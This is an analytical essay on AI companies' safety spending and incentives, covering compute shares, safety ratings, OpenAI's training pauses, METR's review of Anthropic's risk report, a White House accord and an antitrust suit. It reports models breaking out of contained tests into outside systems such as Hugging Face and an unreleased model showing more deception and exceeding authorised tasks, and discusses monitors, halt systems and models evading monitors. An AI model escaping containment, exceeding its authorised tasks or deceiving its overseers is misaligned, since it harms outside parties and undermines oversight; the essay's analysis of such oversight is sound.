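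The fall at Anthropic happened while the company was growing quickly, which would be worrying if the fall were real, but it may not be. Readers of a second posting of the analysis pointed out that the count missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science unrelated to its main AI models, which lowers its safety share. Finke notes that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap, and calls the link between the count and actual effort doubtful.

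Secrecy creates a larger problem, because companies publish safety findings far more readily than methods for improving their models. Suppose a lab completes 100 safety projects and 400 projects to improve its models. If it publishes all the safety projects and 40 of the others, safety makes up 71% of its publications but only 20% of its work. If it then publishes more of its work on improving models, safety's share of its publications falls even though the lab is doing the same mix of work.

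Computing power is a better measure, since it is expensive and the companies record how they use it. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week may be unrepresentative, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work. Some safety work, such as reading a model's answers or writing rules for its use, needs many people but little computing power. Anthropic's original post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, says that outside evaluators based at the company will monitor such figures, which would make them more credible.

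OpenAI says its new system for monitoring its riskiest research adds about 20% to the computing power that research uses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure applies only to the monitored research, so it does not show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's research, it would add only 2% to the total. OpenAI's record is also a reason to treat promised shares with caution. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team the next year, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share.

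Independent ratings combine many such indicators. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. A panel of experts grades each company on matters such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very capable systems. The table shows the overall grades of five American developers in the December 2025 edition.

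| Company | Main source of money | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors | C+ |
| OpenAI | Investors | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Profits of its parent company | C |
| Meta | Its own profits | D |
| xAI | Investors (now part of SpaceX) | D |

None of the five scored better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Companies score higher on the index for publishing policies and answering questions, so a secretive company would get a lower grade than an open one that took the same precautions. The grades also predate the events of 2026.

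### What five companies can show

The two companies that fund themselves from their own profits did no better than the three investor-funded ones, and Meta did worse than two of those three. This is some evidence against the idea that rich technology companies are automatically careful, but it is not evidence that wealth makes them careless. If grades were unrelated to funding, the two rich companies would take the bottom two places out of five by chance one time in ten, so even the most lopsided result possible would not meet the usual standard of statistical significance.

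The companies also differ in ways that have little to do with money. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, partly because of concerns about safety, and a new company has to raise money from investors. Its high grade could come from the founders' priorities, and would then not be evidence about the effect of its funding. Rose solved this problem for airlines by comparing each one with its own average. Researchers could do the same for AI companies if they published their safety shares every quarter. A fall in Anthropic's 6% after the share sale, with no change in how the company defines safety work, would be more informative than any ranking of the five companies.

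In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real outside systems during tests that were meant to be contained. A shortage of money cannot explain these lapses, because they happened at Google and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on investors. Careless test design and haste are more likely causes, and all four companies had reason to hurry.

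### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin attributes this to two events. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules.

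Rivalry should have discouraged this pause, and Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down. Two weeks is about a sixth of the gap that separated the best closed models from the best downloadable one. OpenAI's cash made the pause affordable, and the company has said it will not charge customers for the extra monitoring, but it also had cash before July. The public breach and the test results better explain the timing. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had merged its safety and research groups as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

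OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These precautions came after the damage, like the railroads' spending on track after the derailments of the 1970s, and they show that OpenAI could have afforded them earlier.

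OpenAI's motive for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is harder to identify. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Publicity may have mattered, since the release would have followed two months of bad news. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a business that gives a model access to its email and accounts will soon notice if the model deceives it or exceeds its instructions. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will delay a product with faults its customers can detect, but weaker evidence that it would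 delay one that endangered people other than its customers.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in a report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim, and its best guess was also that the risk was low (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

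If METR is right, Anthropic's good record so far is weak evidence of how it will do with stronger models, much as a few years without a meltdown are weak evidence that a reactor is safe. The company has plenty of cash, so a lack of money does not explain the weaknesses. Competition for staff time is a more plausible cause, and some of the problems may have no known solution yet. Coxon, an employee who had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, according to the news site The State of AI.

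The trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had also rewritten one of its danger thresholds, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons and now covers only AI that can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but a company that sets its own limits can change them when they become expensive, while an airline cannot change the government's maintenance rules.

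AI companies deserve some credit for giving critics access. In November OpenAI began giving METR and three other organisations access to its offices and systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's rules for this access on conflicts of interest and publication. The most likely motive is publicity, since the companies want the public and lawmakers to believe their claims, and outside confirmation is more convincing than another company report.

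### Why the leaders asked to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and allow evaluators on their premises, and it would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

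On one reading, the companies are asking for relief from a race that none of them can leave on its own, and each would slow down only if the others did. This fits the models in which each developer goes faster than all of them would like. It also fits what the companies do. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept evaluators unilaterally but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist calls for international coordination. On the same day, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported good progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but added that very rapid self-improvement might not be desirable.

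Alternatively, the leaders may want rules that protect them from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fixed costs make this plausible. If evaluators, audits and reports cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. Amodei's rules are for leading developers, so most start-ups would be spared until they came close to the frontier, which is also when they would begin to threaten the leaders.

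How the waiting period affects a leading lab depends on which other labs must obey it. Suppose one lab finishes a powerful model on 1 January and a second lab matches it on 1 March. If both must wait 90 days, the first can use its model for research from 1 April and the second from 30 May, so the leader keeps its two-month lead. If the second lab is in a country without the rule, it can start on 1 March, and the leader falls a month behind. An American leader that cared only about its market position would therefore want the rule for American companies if it saw them as a bigger threat than Chinese ones.

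Both motives can be present at once, and it is unclear from the proposals which is stronger. A better test would be whether the leaders support terms that would take away their advantage, such as a longer wait for whichever company is ahead or public funding for smaller companies' audits.

### An accord and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

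The accord does little to slow AI companies down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president used the signing to back a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Reactor owners police each other through INPO with some success. But INPO is backed by a regulator that can close a reactor, whereas the accord offers only a planned board of about ten people and the possibility of later laws. AI companies share one motive with reactor owners, since a disaster at one company could bring harsh rules for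 all.

Cooperation also carries a legal risk that reactor owners largely avoided, because they seldom competed for customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

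The subscribers' complaint has merit even if every executive is sincere. An agreement to delay better models would deprive customers of something they want and save each company the cost of keeping up, whatever it did for public safety. A law that set the pace of releases would remove most of the legal risk and let elected officials, rather than the companies that might profit, judge whether the delay was justified.

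### What customers can see

A Fortune profile of Anthropic has a section headed "Safety leads to sales", which is probably true for some kinds of safety. Businesses can test whether a model invents facts, leaks data or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and they will pay more for one that does not. As in the hospital markets, competition can improve quality that buyers can observe.

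Customers can't see most of what affects the risk of a catastrophe. They don't know whether an unreleased model has tried to evade its monitors, or how well a company protects its models from theft. Nobody who used Claude could have noticed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for millions of contractors' chats. Even METR, which had more access than any customer, was unsure whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a serious problem. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as its first goal, but Chakravorti complains that such disclosures describe effort rather than results.

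The clearest case of a leading developer giving up business for a principle is Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to its supply chain. Nolan reports that the designation was still in force in October and that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could drive away other customers too. The founders' convictions probably explain the refusal better than profit does, although a reputation for having principles may also attract customers and staff.

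### A trillion-dollar company and a larger disaster

Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion makes it far better able to pay for harm than any airline or utility, but that value is small compared with the cost of the worst disasters its own prospectus describes. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, 2020) estimates the pandemic's cost to the United States alone at $16 trillion. If someone used an AI model to cause an equally costly pandemic, and a court held the developer responsible, Anthropic's entire value would cover about 11% of the harm, and that of a $4 trillion company would cover 25%.

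Anthropic's owners would therefore have a financial reason to take a precaution against such a disaster only if it cost no more than 11% of its value to society. In practice the limit would be lower, because investigators might never prove which model the attacker had used, and much of the company's value would disappear after the disaster.

Investors with shares in many companies would lose money on the others too if one company caused an AI catastrophe, so they have a broader interest in safety than that company's share price suggests. They have little say at Anthropic, where the founders control most shareholder votes. The founders and their staff would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else, and that may restrain them more than any lawsuit. Insurers charge careless factories higher premiums, but they are unlikely to put similar pressure on AI companies to prevent a catastrophe.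 Anthropic tells investors that the entire insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.
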